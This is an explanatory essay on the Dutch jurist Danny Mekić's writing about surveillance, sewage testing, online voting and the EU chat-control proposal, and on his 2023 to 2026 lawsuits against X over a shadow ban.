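# Danny Mekić on AI, surveillance and European digital regulation

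## Mekić's career and early writing on technology, to mid-2023

Danny Mekić, born in Amsterdam in 1987, is a Dutch jurist, technology adviser and opinion writer. His work concerns how governments and companies use digital technology, especially data about people. His best-known work, from 2023 onward, consists of a campaign against a European Union proposal to scan private messages and lawsuits against the social media platform X, which had hidden his account from other users. Before that, he spent twenty years in the internet business and argued in essays, newspapers and a law journal about when people should trust or refuse a technology.

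Mekić taught himself to program. According to *About Danny*, the biography on his website, he began volunteering at 12 for Het Net, an early Dutch internet provider, and helped to build Clubs.nl, a social networking site that had a million users in 2000. He founded his first company in 2002, at 15, and left secondary school two years later. The company moved into web hosting. *Danny Mekić*, a 2011 profile in the student magazine *Folia*, put the company's staff at ten full-time employees and four freelancers.

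In 2007 Mekić passed the University of Amsterdam's entrance exam for people without a school diploma. He studied law there and also worked part-time as a paralegal in information law. In *The world is not a rainbow*, a 2012 interview for the annual conference of the Dutch bar, he said that studying law had shown him how much of a jurist he was, since he likes to reduce a question to its basics and to "black-and-white situations". He also does this in his articles, which sometimes weakens them.

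Mekić founded the consultancy NewTeam in 2011 to advise the boards of large organisations on technology and media. He also sat on a government advisory board that promoted entrepreneurship among school students, co-founded a young people's movement called G500 and often appeared on Dutch radio and television as a technology expert. Although he criticises how companies and states use data, he also earns his living by advising companies and governments, as *Danny Mekić*, his speaker's page at the privacy conference CPDP, openly states.

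Mekić is now an external PhD candidate at eLaw, the centre for law and digital technologies at Leiden University, which means he is writing his thesis without holding a research post there. Eindhoven University of Technology jointly supervises the thesis, whose subject is "Human dignity, the fundamental right to privacy and digital technologies". He had not finished it by April 2026, when his Leiden University profile page, *Danny Mekic*, still listed him as a candidate.

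According to his biography, he also writes regularly for *de Volkskrant*, *NRC Handelsblad* and the *Financial Times*. But the publication list on Leiden University's *Danny Mekic*, which starts in 2022, contains six pieces in *de Volkskrant*, two in *Trouw*, one in *NRC* and none in the *Financial Times*, alongside articles and case notes in Dutch law journals. Four of the *Volkskrant* pieces are from January 2024, when he was the paper's guest columnist for a month, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić guest columnist for de Volkskrant* (2024). The *NRC* piece is an opinion article from March 2024, and an older item headed "NRC" on his website's *Interviews* page is an interview with him. Neither source shows a regular column in *NRC*, so "NRC columnist" would be the wrong description of him.

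Three EU laws recur in his work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, sets the conditions on which organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over it, such as the right to see it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms. Among other things, it requires a platform that removes a user's post or restricts an account to tell the user why. The AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, and places duties on those who build or deploy certain others. Only the GDPR matters much to what he wrote before mid-2023.

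### Trust as a condition of useful technology

Mekić published *Technology should work for us, not rule us* in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about mass surveillance by American intelligence. The entrepreneur Hans Biesheuvel had asked him to join a shadow cabinet as Minister of Technology, and the essay is a sort of opening statement for that imaginary post.

Mekić begins by arguing that technology can bring jobs, lower public spending, safety and comfort, provided that it serves goals society has set in advance. He then gives two reasons why the Netherlands was missing out on these benefits. One is incompetence. By his figures, the public transport chip card had cost 3 billion euros, and a tracking device for cars had cost 250 million without ever being used. He does not blame the government's engineers. He says they are too few and too scattered, and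 that officials consult them too late. As a remedy, he points to the state's former computer centre, which pooled such knowledge until the government privatised it in the 1990s. He also wants public bodies to adopt open standards so that any company can take part.

The other reason is spying. People use technology "more and more intimately", he writes, while governments use the same devices to watch them. He argues that if this continues, people will stop trusting technology and wanting to use it, and its benefits will be lost. He therefore concludes that government must ensure that people can keep trusting technology.

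The weak step in Mekić's argument is the assumption that people who distrust a technology will stop using it. They may keep using it because it is convenient or because they have no choice. People bought smartphones in ever larger numbers after Snowden, and a citizen who distrusts a government website may have no other way to reach the service behind it. A defender of Mekić could answer that people are harmed by depending on systems they have reason to fear. That is a better argument, but it is about freedom, while the essay's case rests on lost economic and social benefits. Mekić also does not explain what should make a government restrain itself when, by his account, it is also doing the spying. He proposes more engineers and bigger research budgets but no legal limits, which are the main subject of his next major piece on the topic.

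### Sewage testing and data creep

In 2022 Mekić published an article in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a general law journal. The article's title translates roughly as "Sewage research: data creep and the GDPR are lying in wait". Data creep is the gradual use of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. In March 2023 he published a 115-page book in English on the same subject, *Wastewater surveillance of coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 and the GDPR*.

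People who carry the coronavirus often shed particles of it in their faeces, even before they have symptoms, according to *Sewage as an indicator of health* by RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health. Staff at each treatment plant collect sewage over 24 hours, in proportion to the flow. RIVM measures the virus in the sample and corrects for the volume of water to estimate how much virus the population served by that plant is shedding. The programme covers more than 300 plants, and RIVM stores some of the untreated sewage in a biobank for later research.

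The GDPR applies only if any of this involves personal data, meaning information about people whom someone can identify. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out, even by combining the information with other data, using means that are reasonably likely to be used. Researchers held that their measurements could not lead back to individuals. Mekić answers that this depends on circumstances, which change. In his book he examines them one by one: the number of sampling sites, the population behind each, how common the infection is, how many people take a test, how often and how fast the laboratory measures, how much people travel, how many are vaccinated, and which other datasets the same authorities hold.

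A simplified case shows how these factors interact. Suppose a sewage plant on a small island serves about 900 people, and its sewage tests positive in a week when the virus has almost disappeared from the region. The regional health service, which keeps individual coronavirus test results, has one positive result from the island that week. The sewage reading very probably concerns that person, whose name is in the file. In a city of half a million at the height of a wave, the same reading would not concern anyone in particular. Mekić therefore devotes separate, chapter-length analyses to Schiermonnikoog and Vlieland, two thinly populated islands in the north, and to Schiphol airport.

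In such a case the reading would reveal little, since the health service already knew of the infection. Mekić worries more about future uses. Genetic sequencing extracts more information from the same sample, sampling robots could work closer to people's homes, and RIVM was planning to look for signs of stress, lifestyle and non-communicable disease. RIVM itself has described how sewage might provide information about diabetes, obesity and some cancers, and how municipalities could use the diabetes figures to guide their health policies.

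The official reply is in RIVM's *Afwegingskader voor verzoeken aan het NRS voor gebruik van data* (2023), a framework for deciding who may use the programme's data and samples. RIVM holds that the programme complies with the GDPR because it measures whole treatment plants. Even the smallest, on Schiermonnikoog, serves more than 900 residents, so nobody can trace virus particles to a person or household. Hetebrij and Roex (2024), in a presentation on the RIVM programme, point out the medical benefit that sewage measurements cover everybody, including people without symptoms and people who never take a test. Neelke Doorn (2022), who works on technology and values at Delft University of Technology, argues that if the realistic alternative is compulsory testing, pooled sewage is the less drastic way to learn the same thing, and it can be fairer where some groups have poor access to clinics.

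This is a strong reply for the pandemic programme, since a government has few less intrusive ways to find out where a dangerous virus is spreading. But the figure of 900 residents does not settle the legal question, because population size is only one of Mekić's factors and RIVM concedes most of the others. In its framework, RIVM warns that reusing the data and linking them to other records could produce traceable information about people's health without their knowledge or consent, and that sampling a single neighbourhood or institution could raise privacy objections. The two sides are closer than the title of the 2022 article suggests, and they differ mainly over how reassuring the present arrangement is.

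On data creep, Mekić was right that a purpose limit like the programme's can change. The founding agreement, quoted in the framework, allows stored data and samples to be used only for purposes compatible with the fight against the coronavirus, "unless the Parties agree otherwise". It also records that all the parties wish to extend the system to other health measurements. Supporters of wider use were thinking beyond health as well. *De rol van waterschappen bij rioolwateronderzoek* (Jansen, van Leeuwen and ter Laak, 2023) discussed what the authorities could learn from sewage about public safety. However, the parties were open about their intention to extend the system, each extension requires a signed addendum, and a review committee must refuse a request for stored samples if the results could be traced to persons or groups. The expansion has also been slower than Mekić feared. In a more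 recent overview, RIVM is still "exploring" whether to expand the research.

Doorn shares the worry, calling it function creep, and gives the example of motorway cameras that authorities installed to monitor traffic and now use for criminal investigation. Steps that each look reasonable may not be reasonable together. But the GDPR argument is limited, because a law about identifiable people may barely apply to harms that don't require identifying anyone. An insurer might raise premiums in a neighbourhood whose sewage suggests unhealthy living, or police might concentrate on a district with high drug readings. Doorn would therefore focus less on how authorities collect sewage data and more on what anyone may do with the results. In Doorn's view, public health uses are acceptable if the data are aggregated enough, but searching for illegal drug use is not a legitimate task for a water authority.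 This approach is better for harms to groups, while Mekić's test remains the right one for small populations and for sampling close to the home.

### The case against online voting

Mekić accepted the sewage technology but wanted the law to limit it, whereas he opposed any system for online voting. *Digital voting in elections is easy, but the drawbacks are too severe*, published in *Trouw* in March 2023, responded to Eelco Keij and Anita Pannebakker, who had called postal voting outdated for the 500,000 eligible Dutch voters abroad and had suggested voting over the internet.

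Mekić's argument rests on two conflicting requirements. An election must be secret, so that nobody can learn how a given person voted, and open to checking, so that everybody can see that the count matches what voters chose. Paper voting meets both requirements, because people can watch the count and postal voters use two envelopes, which let officials check the right to vote separately from the ballot. Software has trouble meeting both at once on a large scale, and Mekić attributes this to the nature of the technology, which better computers would not change. The stakes are also unequal, since software would make voting more convenient for half a million people, but a single hack or malfunction could throw the whole national result into doubt.

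A common defence of online voting, made in an opinion piece in the Belgian trade magazine Computable, is that people already send confidential data over the internet when they bank online. The comparison fails for the reason Mekić gives. A bank records who paid whom, so customers can check their statements and dispute false entries, but a voting system that let voters check their votes in this way would end the secret ballot.

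There are better replies to Mekić's argument. Postal voting also fails people when ballots arrive late or never arrive, and a lost vote is also a defect in the integrity of an election. Mekić grants that voting from abroad is "no mean feat" but doesn't discuss the difficulty further. Internet voting for this group had respectable support in The Hague. A member of parliament who proposed legislation to allow it told a debate that the cabinet had responded positively, with conditions, according to the record held by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications service. Estonia has let its citizens vote online since 2005, but Mekić mentions the country only for error messages that left voters unsure whether their vote had counted. Cryptographers have also designed systems that let voters check that the count includes their vote without revealing it to others, though these do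 not remove the risk of a compromised phone or laptop, and few voters could follow the proof.

Mekić's earlier writing creates a further difficulty. In *Digital voting*, a July 2016 article against a plan for an online referendum in Rotterdam, he preferred the polling booth mainly because people who vote at home may be threatened or bribed. This is a valid objection to online voting, but it applies equally to voting by post, which he defended in 2023 as a good guarantee of secrecy, in an article that does not mention coercion. Estonia at least offers a partial remedy by letting people vote again and counting only their last vote.

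The 2016 article also dismissed voting computers inside polling stations as gimmicks that "solve no problem whatsoever". By then, a Dutch commission had made a serious case for one version of them. Under its proposal, which Officiële bekendmakingen also carries, a machine prints the voter's choice on paper and stores nothing electronically. The commission expected fewer counting errors and easier access for people with disabilities, some of whom could then vote without help. A printed ballot that the voter can read and officials can recount by hand meets both demands in Mekić's 2023 argument. The proposal doesn't undermine his objection to internet voting, but he needed an argument beyond price against computers in polling stations.

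## The campaign against scanning private messages, from 2023

Seven months after his article on online voting, Mekić challenged the European Commission over a regulation it had proposed in May 2022 against child sexual abuse material online. Critics call the proposal, known as the CSAM regulation, "chat control" because it would have allowed authorities to make companies search their customers' private messages.

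### What the 2022 proposal required

Under the Commission's plan, a company that runs a messaging app or stores people's files would first have to assess the risk that abusers use its service, and then take steps to lower it. If a significant risk remained, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would require the company to search the service for a limited period. The company would report what it found to a new EU Centre, which would discard plainly unfounded reports and pass the rest to the police.

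An order could cover known images, new images and grooming. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026) explains these terms. Known images have already been confirmed as abuse. To find them, software turns each image on a service into a short code, a sort of fingerprint, and compares it with a list of codes for known images. New images are not in any database, so software has to classify what they show using patterns it has learned. Grooming means an adult approaching a child online in order to sexually abuse the child. To detect it, software has to interpret conversations.

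On a service without end-to-end encryption, the company can do all this on its own servers, where it can read the messages. WhatsApp and Signal can't do this because the sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. To obey a detection order, such an app would have to check messages on the phone itself, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Commission's original draft included client-side scanning.

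Client-side scanning leaves encryption intact, but users can no longer be sure that nobody else checks their content. A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that it is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. Users also have no say over what the software looks for, so a later government could extend the list. Mekić was worried about the same kind of data creep with sewage data.

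### The case for detection

The Commission mainly argues that scanning already works. According to Digital Watch's *EU moves to extend child abuse detection rules*, the Commission says platforms' reports have helped identify abuse and support criminal investigations for more than fifteen years. It argues that offenders could more easily share images and groom children if detection stopped. EU lawmakers later wrote, in a passage that Europalov reproduces, that companies' voluntary work helps in "enabling the identification and rescue of victims", and that the abuse severely violates victims' dignity and physical and mental integrity.

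Child-protection groups make a similar case. According to anoni.net, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, argued in November 2025 that companies already use an effective way to find known images without invading their users' privacy. A coalition of child rights advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild, wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. A child whose abuse images circulate in private chats also has a claim to privacy, and leaving those chats unscanned does nothing to protect it.

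### Mekić's four objections

In *Undermining Democracy*, the English version of an article that *de Volkskrant* published on 13 October 2023, Mekić first objected that the law would scan everybody's messages, including those of people whom nobody suspects of a crime. He relied on *Chat Control*, a campaign page by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, which describes the proposal as a duty on providers to search all private chats, messages and emails. This description omits a step, because a company would have had to search only after an order against its particular service. The objection still holds, because a judge who issued an order against WhatsApp would consider evidence about the service, not about the people using it, as a judge does before allowing the police to search a house. The order could then reach millions of users who had given no cause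 for suspicion.

He next objected that artificial intelligence cannot accurately detect criminal activity and "will falsely report millions of innocent citizens as suspects". This claim needs numerical support more than any other in the article.

His third point was that the proposal would be ineffective because criminals would delete the apps or move to the dark web. This goes too far, because companies have been reporting offenders for years, so many evidently stay on ordinary services even though scanning is no secret. In November 2026 Spain's representative in Brussels also mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. Mekić's argument is stronger for careful offenders, who are the most likely to leave. Scanning would then catch mostly careless ones, while everybody else's messages would still be inspected.

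Finally, he called the proposal incompatible with privacy, freedom of communication and the presumption of innocence. He cited privacy regulators and the legal experts of the Council itself, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. EU law allows limits on privacy if they are proportionate and leave the core of the right intact, and a general search of what people write to each other is hard to reconcile with that rule. The presumption of innocence is a weaker argument, because an automatic search is not a criminal charge and a court must still treat a flagged person as innocent.

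Mekić wanted the Commission to withdraw the proposal or to amend it, as Germany had suggested, so that enough governments could support it. He did not discuss the rights of the children in the images or how the police should find them without scanning, so someone could accept all four objections and still think Europe needed some other law against the same abuse.

### How many false reports?

Mekić gave no error rate to support "millions". The calculation below is an illustration, and all its inputs are assumptions. Suppose people in the EU send 10 billion messages a day over the scanned services, of which 1 billion are images and the rest text. Nearly all of these are innocent, so the number of false alarms is roughly the number of items scanned multiplied by the share of innocent items that the software wrongly flags.

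| Target | Items scanned per day | Assumed rate of false alarms | False alarms per day | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 365 |
| New images, weaker software | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 365 million |
| New images, better software | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| Grooming | 9 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 90,000 | about 33 million |

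At this volume, even a rate of one in 365,000 yields a million false alarms a year from images alone. Software that assesses new pictures or conversations could easily have a higher rate, since a family's photo of a toddler in the bath may look much like the material it was trained to detect. The claim of "millions" is therefore plausible for new pictures and conversations. It is weak for known images, because the software only compares fingerprints and an innocent picture rarely resembles a listed one closely enough to match. The remaining risk is mainly that someone listed the wrong picture.

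Flags for new images are even less reliable because abuse material is rare. If one image in a million is new abuse material and the software finds 90% of it, it would correctly flag 900 images a day. The weaker software would also raise a million false alarms a day, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. With the better software, nearly half would be right.

Mekić's word "suspects" is also too strong. One person may cause several false alarms, and staff at the company or the EU Centre could discard many of them before the police saw them. But the staff would have to look at the image of the toddler in the bath, and that is an intrusion even if they then delete the report.

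Both sides overstate what their evidence shows. Mekić wrote about AI's errors as if they applied to everything the law would detect. The IWF's statement about effective and private technology concerns only known images, so it doesn't support scanning conversations.

### The advertisements on X

Mekić's other accusation was about how the Commission had promoted its proposal. According to leaked minutes, it became clear in the Council on 14 September 2023 that too few governments supported it. The next day, Mekić wrote, Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, began a paid campaign on X in the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic, all of which had been unwilling to vote for the proposal. The advertisements, viewed more than four million times, combined pictures of young girls and sinister-looking men with ominous music, which Mekić called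 a form of emotional blackmail.

The Dutch parliament had passed two motions against the proposal, and the government had declared that it would ignore them, according to ds9a.nl's *Transcript Dutch parliamentary hearing on EU Chat Control and Client Side Scanning*, from a hearing held two days before Mekić's article. So the Dutch government may have been less firmly opposed than his list of unwilling countries suggests.

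Mekić's evidence came from X, which publishes files on the advertisements it has shown, including the audiences that advertisers chose or excluded. He linked to seven of these files, one per country, and to 19 posts by the Commission's home affairs department. When the files seemed to have disappeared from X in November, he directed readers to copies elsewhere. Readers can therefore check most of what he wrote about the targeting.

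The posts can also be dated, because the number in a post's web address encodes when the post was created. One of the 19 dates from 20 July 2023, eight weeks before the Council meeting. The other 18 date from 15 to 25 September. The posts that Mekić assigns to Sweden, Belgium and Portugal appeared on 15 September, the Dutch one on the 18th, and those for Finland, Slovenia and the Czech Republic on the 21st. His start date is therefore right for only three of the seven countries. The July post does not refute him, since the Commission could have written it then and paid to promote it later.

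It is less certain that the meeting caused the campaign. Video advertisements normally take more than a day to prepare, and the department had already promoted its case on X in July. The choice of countries is better evidence of political intent than the date, because a general information campaign would have had little reason to concentrate on countries whose governments were withholding their votes.

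The files also showed that the Commission had excluded people interested in Julian Assange, which Mekić takes as a sign of concern for privacy, and people interested in "brexit", "nexit", Viktor Orbán, Nigel Farage or the German party AfD. It had also excluded those interested in Christianity, for reasons Mekić found unclear. X's software then looked for users likely to respond among those who remained, and he called the result "an uncritical echo chamber". That overstates the filter's effect, because many people who care about privacy have never shown an interest in Assange and could still have seen the advertisements.

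### The legal claim and the opinion survey

Mekić argued that this targeting broke X's own advertising policy, the GDPR and Article 26(3) of the DSA. That article bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from using such data without explicit consent or another specific ground.

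The Commission had excluded people with these interests rather than targeted them, but X processes the same information either way, because it must identify people interested in the AfD to keep an advertisement away from them. An interest also doesn't always reflect an opinion, since a journalist may follow Farage for work. The EU's Court of Justice had largely answered this point in 2022, when it held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a trait such as political opinion.

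Mekić's choice of laws needs two corrections. Article 26(3) of the DSA applies to the platform, so the breach he described would be X's, even though the Commission ordered the advertisements and also supervises X under that law. The GDPR does not apply to the Commission, which must follow a very similar regulation for EU institutions.

He also attacked the advertisements' claim that most Europeans supported the proposal. The claim came from a survey that, he wrote, had described only the benefits. Vera Wilde, a methodologist he quotes in a later update, concluded that the survey was invalid because its questions were biased. Mekić then cited polls by YouGov and Novus that "highlighted the drawbacks" and found virtually no support. By his own reasoning, those polls are no better a guide, because stressing the drawbacks would lower support just as leaving them out would raise it. A fair poll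 would have to present both the benefits and the drawbacks to the same people. Neither the Commission's claim of majority support nor Mekić's claim that hardly anybody agreed with the proposal had a sound basis.

### The complaint and the ruling

X hid Mekić's account from its search results after the article appeared, which later led him to go to court. On 16 November 2023 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna led by Max Schrems, complained about the advertisements to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data. *EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill* (Jones, 2023) reported that the complaint concerned "unlawful" advertising meant to sway public opinion. noyb also complained about X to the Dutch data protection authority.

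The Commission publicly described the advertisements as a campaign to raise awareness of its proposal, but this doesn't explain why it avoided showing them to people based on their politics or religion. A government may explain its plans to citizens and pay to reach them. The Commission could also argue that it had only picked keywords from a menu while X handled the data, but that doesn't explain the exclusions either.

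According to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*, the EDPS decided on 13 December 2024 that the Commission had acted illegally. By noyb's account, the EDPS held that the Commission was a controller and so shared responsibility for how X used the data. The advertisements had involved sensitive data about political views, and the Commission had neither explicit consent nor any other legal basis. The EDPS issued a reprimand, a formal finding of illegality with a warning, and considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data watchdog finds* (2024) reported that a spokesperson said only that the Commission took note of the decision and would assess it.

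This confirmed the most serious of Mekić's accusations about the campaign, and he had read the files correctly. However, the EDPS cannot enforce the DSA, and its ruling on data protection did not settle whether the survey was misleading or whether scanning messages would be lawful. Mekić saw the excluded interests as an attempt to avoid critics, while noyb concluded from them that the Commission wanted to reach only liberal and left-wing users.

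His complaint about fair process has support from other campaigners. In *It's time for a heart-to-heart about the EU's surveillance agenda*, Berthélémy and Tomova (2024) wrote that the same department had prioritised meetings with large technology companies and with Thorn, an American developer of detection software, while Johansson refused to meet data protection organisations. Both worked for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the proposal, so they were a party to the dispute.

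### The law in December 2026

Compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, the part of the proposal that Mekić attacked most fiercely, soon lost support. The European Parliament rejected it in November 2023 and asked for time-limited detection orders, approved by a judicial authority and used only as a last resort. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a position that drops compulsory scanning but makes companies' voluntary scanning permanent, as Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules* describes. Breyer called this "a Trojan Horse", according to Euronews (2025). Mekić's article played at most a small part in the change, since governments were already withholding their support before he wrote it.

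EU rules on confidential communications forbid voluntary scanning unless it has a separate legal basis. A temporary exemption that allowed it expired on 3 April 2026, after talks on an extension failed in March. A Council spokesperson told Agence Europe that MEPs had insisted on changing the exemption's scope (*Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). The EDPS (2026) had warned in February that any extension must prevent indiscriminate scanning.

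The Council adopted a new exemption on 23 July 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It lasts until 3 April 2028 and covers known images, new images and grooming, but excludes end-to-end encrypted services. France accepted the text but objected in a statement to the Council that this exclusion was worded very broadly. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

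Mekić's objection to searching people without suspicion applies to this system too, because only the company volunteers, not its users. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, makes the same point and would allow searches only for known material, on a judge's order and against specific suspects. In the negotiations over the permanent law, Parliament takes a similar position and would limit detection to known material, where false alarms are rarest. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for all three targets, and France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised by anoni.net. These governments would therefore include the two targets for which Mekić's "millions" is plausible.

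The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, brought no agreement on private chats. Alexandersson (2026), citing the Council presidency's own note in *Chat Control 2*, reports that the presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Since then, the provisionally agreed protection of encryption has also come into doubt. Reuter writes that Ireland, which holds the presidency, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning, and the German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan on the device. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reports that the IWF urged the Irish government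 to reach a deal "without delay", warning that children's safety was at risk.

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hope to finish on 8 December. If they fail, companies may continue to scan unencrypted messages under the temporary rule until April 2028.

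## The lawsuits against X over a hidden account, 2023 to 2026

While Mekić was campaigning against the automatic scanning of messages, an automatic filter on X flagged one of his posts as possible child sexual exploitation, and X hid his account. He brought two cases against the company in Amsterdam without a lawyer. X admitted its mistake during the dispute, so the cases were mostly about what a platform must tell users it has restricted.

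### How the account disappeared

The Amsterdam District Court set out the facts in two rulings, one in Dutch on the GDPR (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) and one on the DSA, cited here in English translation (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted a link to a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS about criticism of the CSAM regulation. The post included the headline, which contained "kinderporno", Dutch for child pornography. X's software flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account the same day.

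X later acknowledged that it had stopped suggesting Mekić's name to users who wanted to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and kept them out of the timelines of people who did not follow him. X did not tell him about the restriction, which makes it a shadow ban. He found out on 13 October, when other users told him they could not find him.

*De Volkskrant* published his article about the Commission's advertisements that same day, so some reports treat the article as the cause of the shadow ban. Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* attributes the ban to his post about the article, and Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, to a post accusing the Commission of spreading misleading information. The judgments contradict both. X restricted the account two days before the article appeared, and its lawyers named the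 NOS post as the trigger and said nobody outside the company had reported him. The rulings therefore do not support the idea that X punished Mekić for exposing the Commission. However, the date and the cause both come from X, and he could check them only by seeing the company's records.

He emailed X on 13 and 15 October. X replied automatically that a specialist would review his request and might answer "in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. On 14 November it issued a general statement that its systems look for posts linked to child sexual exploitation and may temporarily restrict an account as a result. X did not say whether this had happened to Mekić, who disputed in court that he had received the statement. X did not give the specific reason until 12 January 2024, when both cases were under way and its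 lawyers wrote that the post of 11 October had set off the filter and had broken no rules.

### The mistake as evidence about scanning

Paddy Leerssen, a researcher in platform law at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024) that there was "no better example" of how badly platforms detect harmful content than a system that treated criticism of the proposed CSAM regulation as abuse material.

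According to the GDPR ruling, the system picks out posts that contain certain words. Such a filter cannot distinguish someone who trades in abuse images from someone who discusses a law against them, and a Dutch speaker can hardly discuss that law without using those words. X wrote that it had safeguards to spare journalists and researchers, but they did not help Mekić, whom X described in court as a journalist with a research interest in automated decisions.

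The incident supports his doubts about software that has to interpret text, though one error does not show how often such software fails. A word filter is also cruder than the software companies would use to look for grooming, so a defender of the proposal could reasonably say that X had built a poor system.

### A small claim under the DSA

Mekić filed his DSA case on 24 October 2023 through the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers cross-border disputes worth up to €5,000. The claimant fills in a form and needs no lawyer. Mekić could use the procedure because the X company responsible for European users is in Dublin. He told the judge that the complexity of ordinary proceedings had put him off.

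X objected that the case was neither small nor simple, because a proper contact point for users would cost far more than the €5,000 limit and the ruling would affect other cases. The judge answered that the simple procedure can be used for difficult legal questions, and that only the claimant's own financial interest counts towards the limit. Otherwise, hardly anyone could use the procedure against a company with millions of customers. X also complained that it would be unable to appeal. That complaint has some merit, because the judge was applying a new law on which there was almost no case law.

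Mekić won his breach of contract claim. He paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account, which was supposed to give his posts priority. X argued that he could still use the main functions, and that its terms allowed it to stop paid services "at any time and for any reason". The judge examined this clause without waiting for Mekić to challenge it. Under the EU directive on unfair terms, a clause may be unfair if it lets a business change what it supplies without a valid reason. The judge held that X could not rely on its clause. Combating child pornography could justify restricting an account, but Mekić's post contained none, so X had broken the contract.

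The court awarded him $1.87, an amount X did not dispute. The judgment does not show the calculation, but the restriction ran from 11 to 16 October, six days of a 31-day month, and $9.68 × 6/31 is $1.87.

On this reasoning, a platform breaks its contract with a paying user whenever a false alarm leads to a restriction, even a short one. A day earlier, in the GDPR case, a different judge of the Rechtbank Amsterdam did not blame X for restricting the account while it investigated, only for failing to inform Mekić properly. The rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but they give little guidance to a platform that wants to hide a suspicious post until someone has looked at it.

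### A breach of Article 17 without an order

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give restricted users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform has restricted and for how long, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can object. X argued that the relevant part of the article covers restrictions on particular posts, whereas it had restricted an account. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides the posts in it.

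X said it had sent Mekić three messages, and the judge found all of them inadequate. The automatic reply from October contained no reasons, and the November statement was too general. The January letter named the post but did not explain the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it.

Even so, Mekić's claims under Article 17 failed. He had asked the court to declare that X had acted unlawfully and to order it to send him a statement of reasons. The judge agreed that X had breached the article but refused both requests, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him, had not claimed any harm from the breach, and no longer needed to learn how to object, since he was already in court. Golunova writes that the court "declared" a violation of Article 17, which slightly overstates the ruling. His requests that X end the restriction and provide full service failed because X had already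 restored the account.

The least satisfactory part of the ruling is that it lets a platform stay silent until a user sues, then avoid a court order by explaining itself. Few users will sue, so X had little to lose by waiting.

He had more success with Article 12, which requires a platform to offer users a contact point for quick and direct communication that does not rely only on automated tools. Mekić said he was told there was no restriction when he used X's form, got an error message from a second form, and found an email address only on an English page that the Dutch site did not lead to. The judge ordered X to give him a working contact point within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. The order covers only him, because a general one would have gone beyond his own interest in the case.

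Leerssen says the $1.87 is, to his knowledge, the first damages award under the DSA. But the judge awarded it for breach of contract, so the ruling does not help users who pay nothing. Leerssen notes that the court did not decide whether a wrongful or secret restriction is itself a ground for damages. Such damages could be substantial. In Belgium, Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279.03 from Meta over undisclosed restrictions, under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

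### Scale, evasion and proof

X also argued that it could not be expected to explain itself to every user it restricts, given the number of posts on the platform. The judge was not persuaded, because X had not substantiated this and the DSA deliberately places heavier duties on the largest platforms.

Leerssen takes the problem more seriously. He had already written that complying with Article 17 could be very costly, and he accepts that explanations might in theory help spammers and criminals evade a platform's filters. But Article 17 has only narrow exceptions, for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement, and no general proportionality test. He suggests that if the duty to explain ever became unworkable, judges could exempt the most trivial restrictions or read the spam exception broadly. For now, he thinks platforms explain far too little.

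Cost is a weak argument for keeping a decision like the one about Mekić secret, because software that can pick out a post and restrict an account can also send a message naming the post and the restriction. Dealing with the replies would cost more, and many would come from people who had broken the rules. Evasion is a better argument, because an abuser who learns which post set off a word filter can try another word. But he can already find out that X has hidden him by searching for his account from a second one, so secrecy mostly works against people who have no reason to suspect anything.

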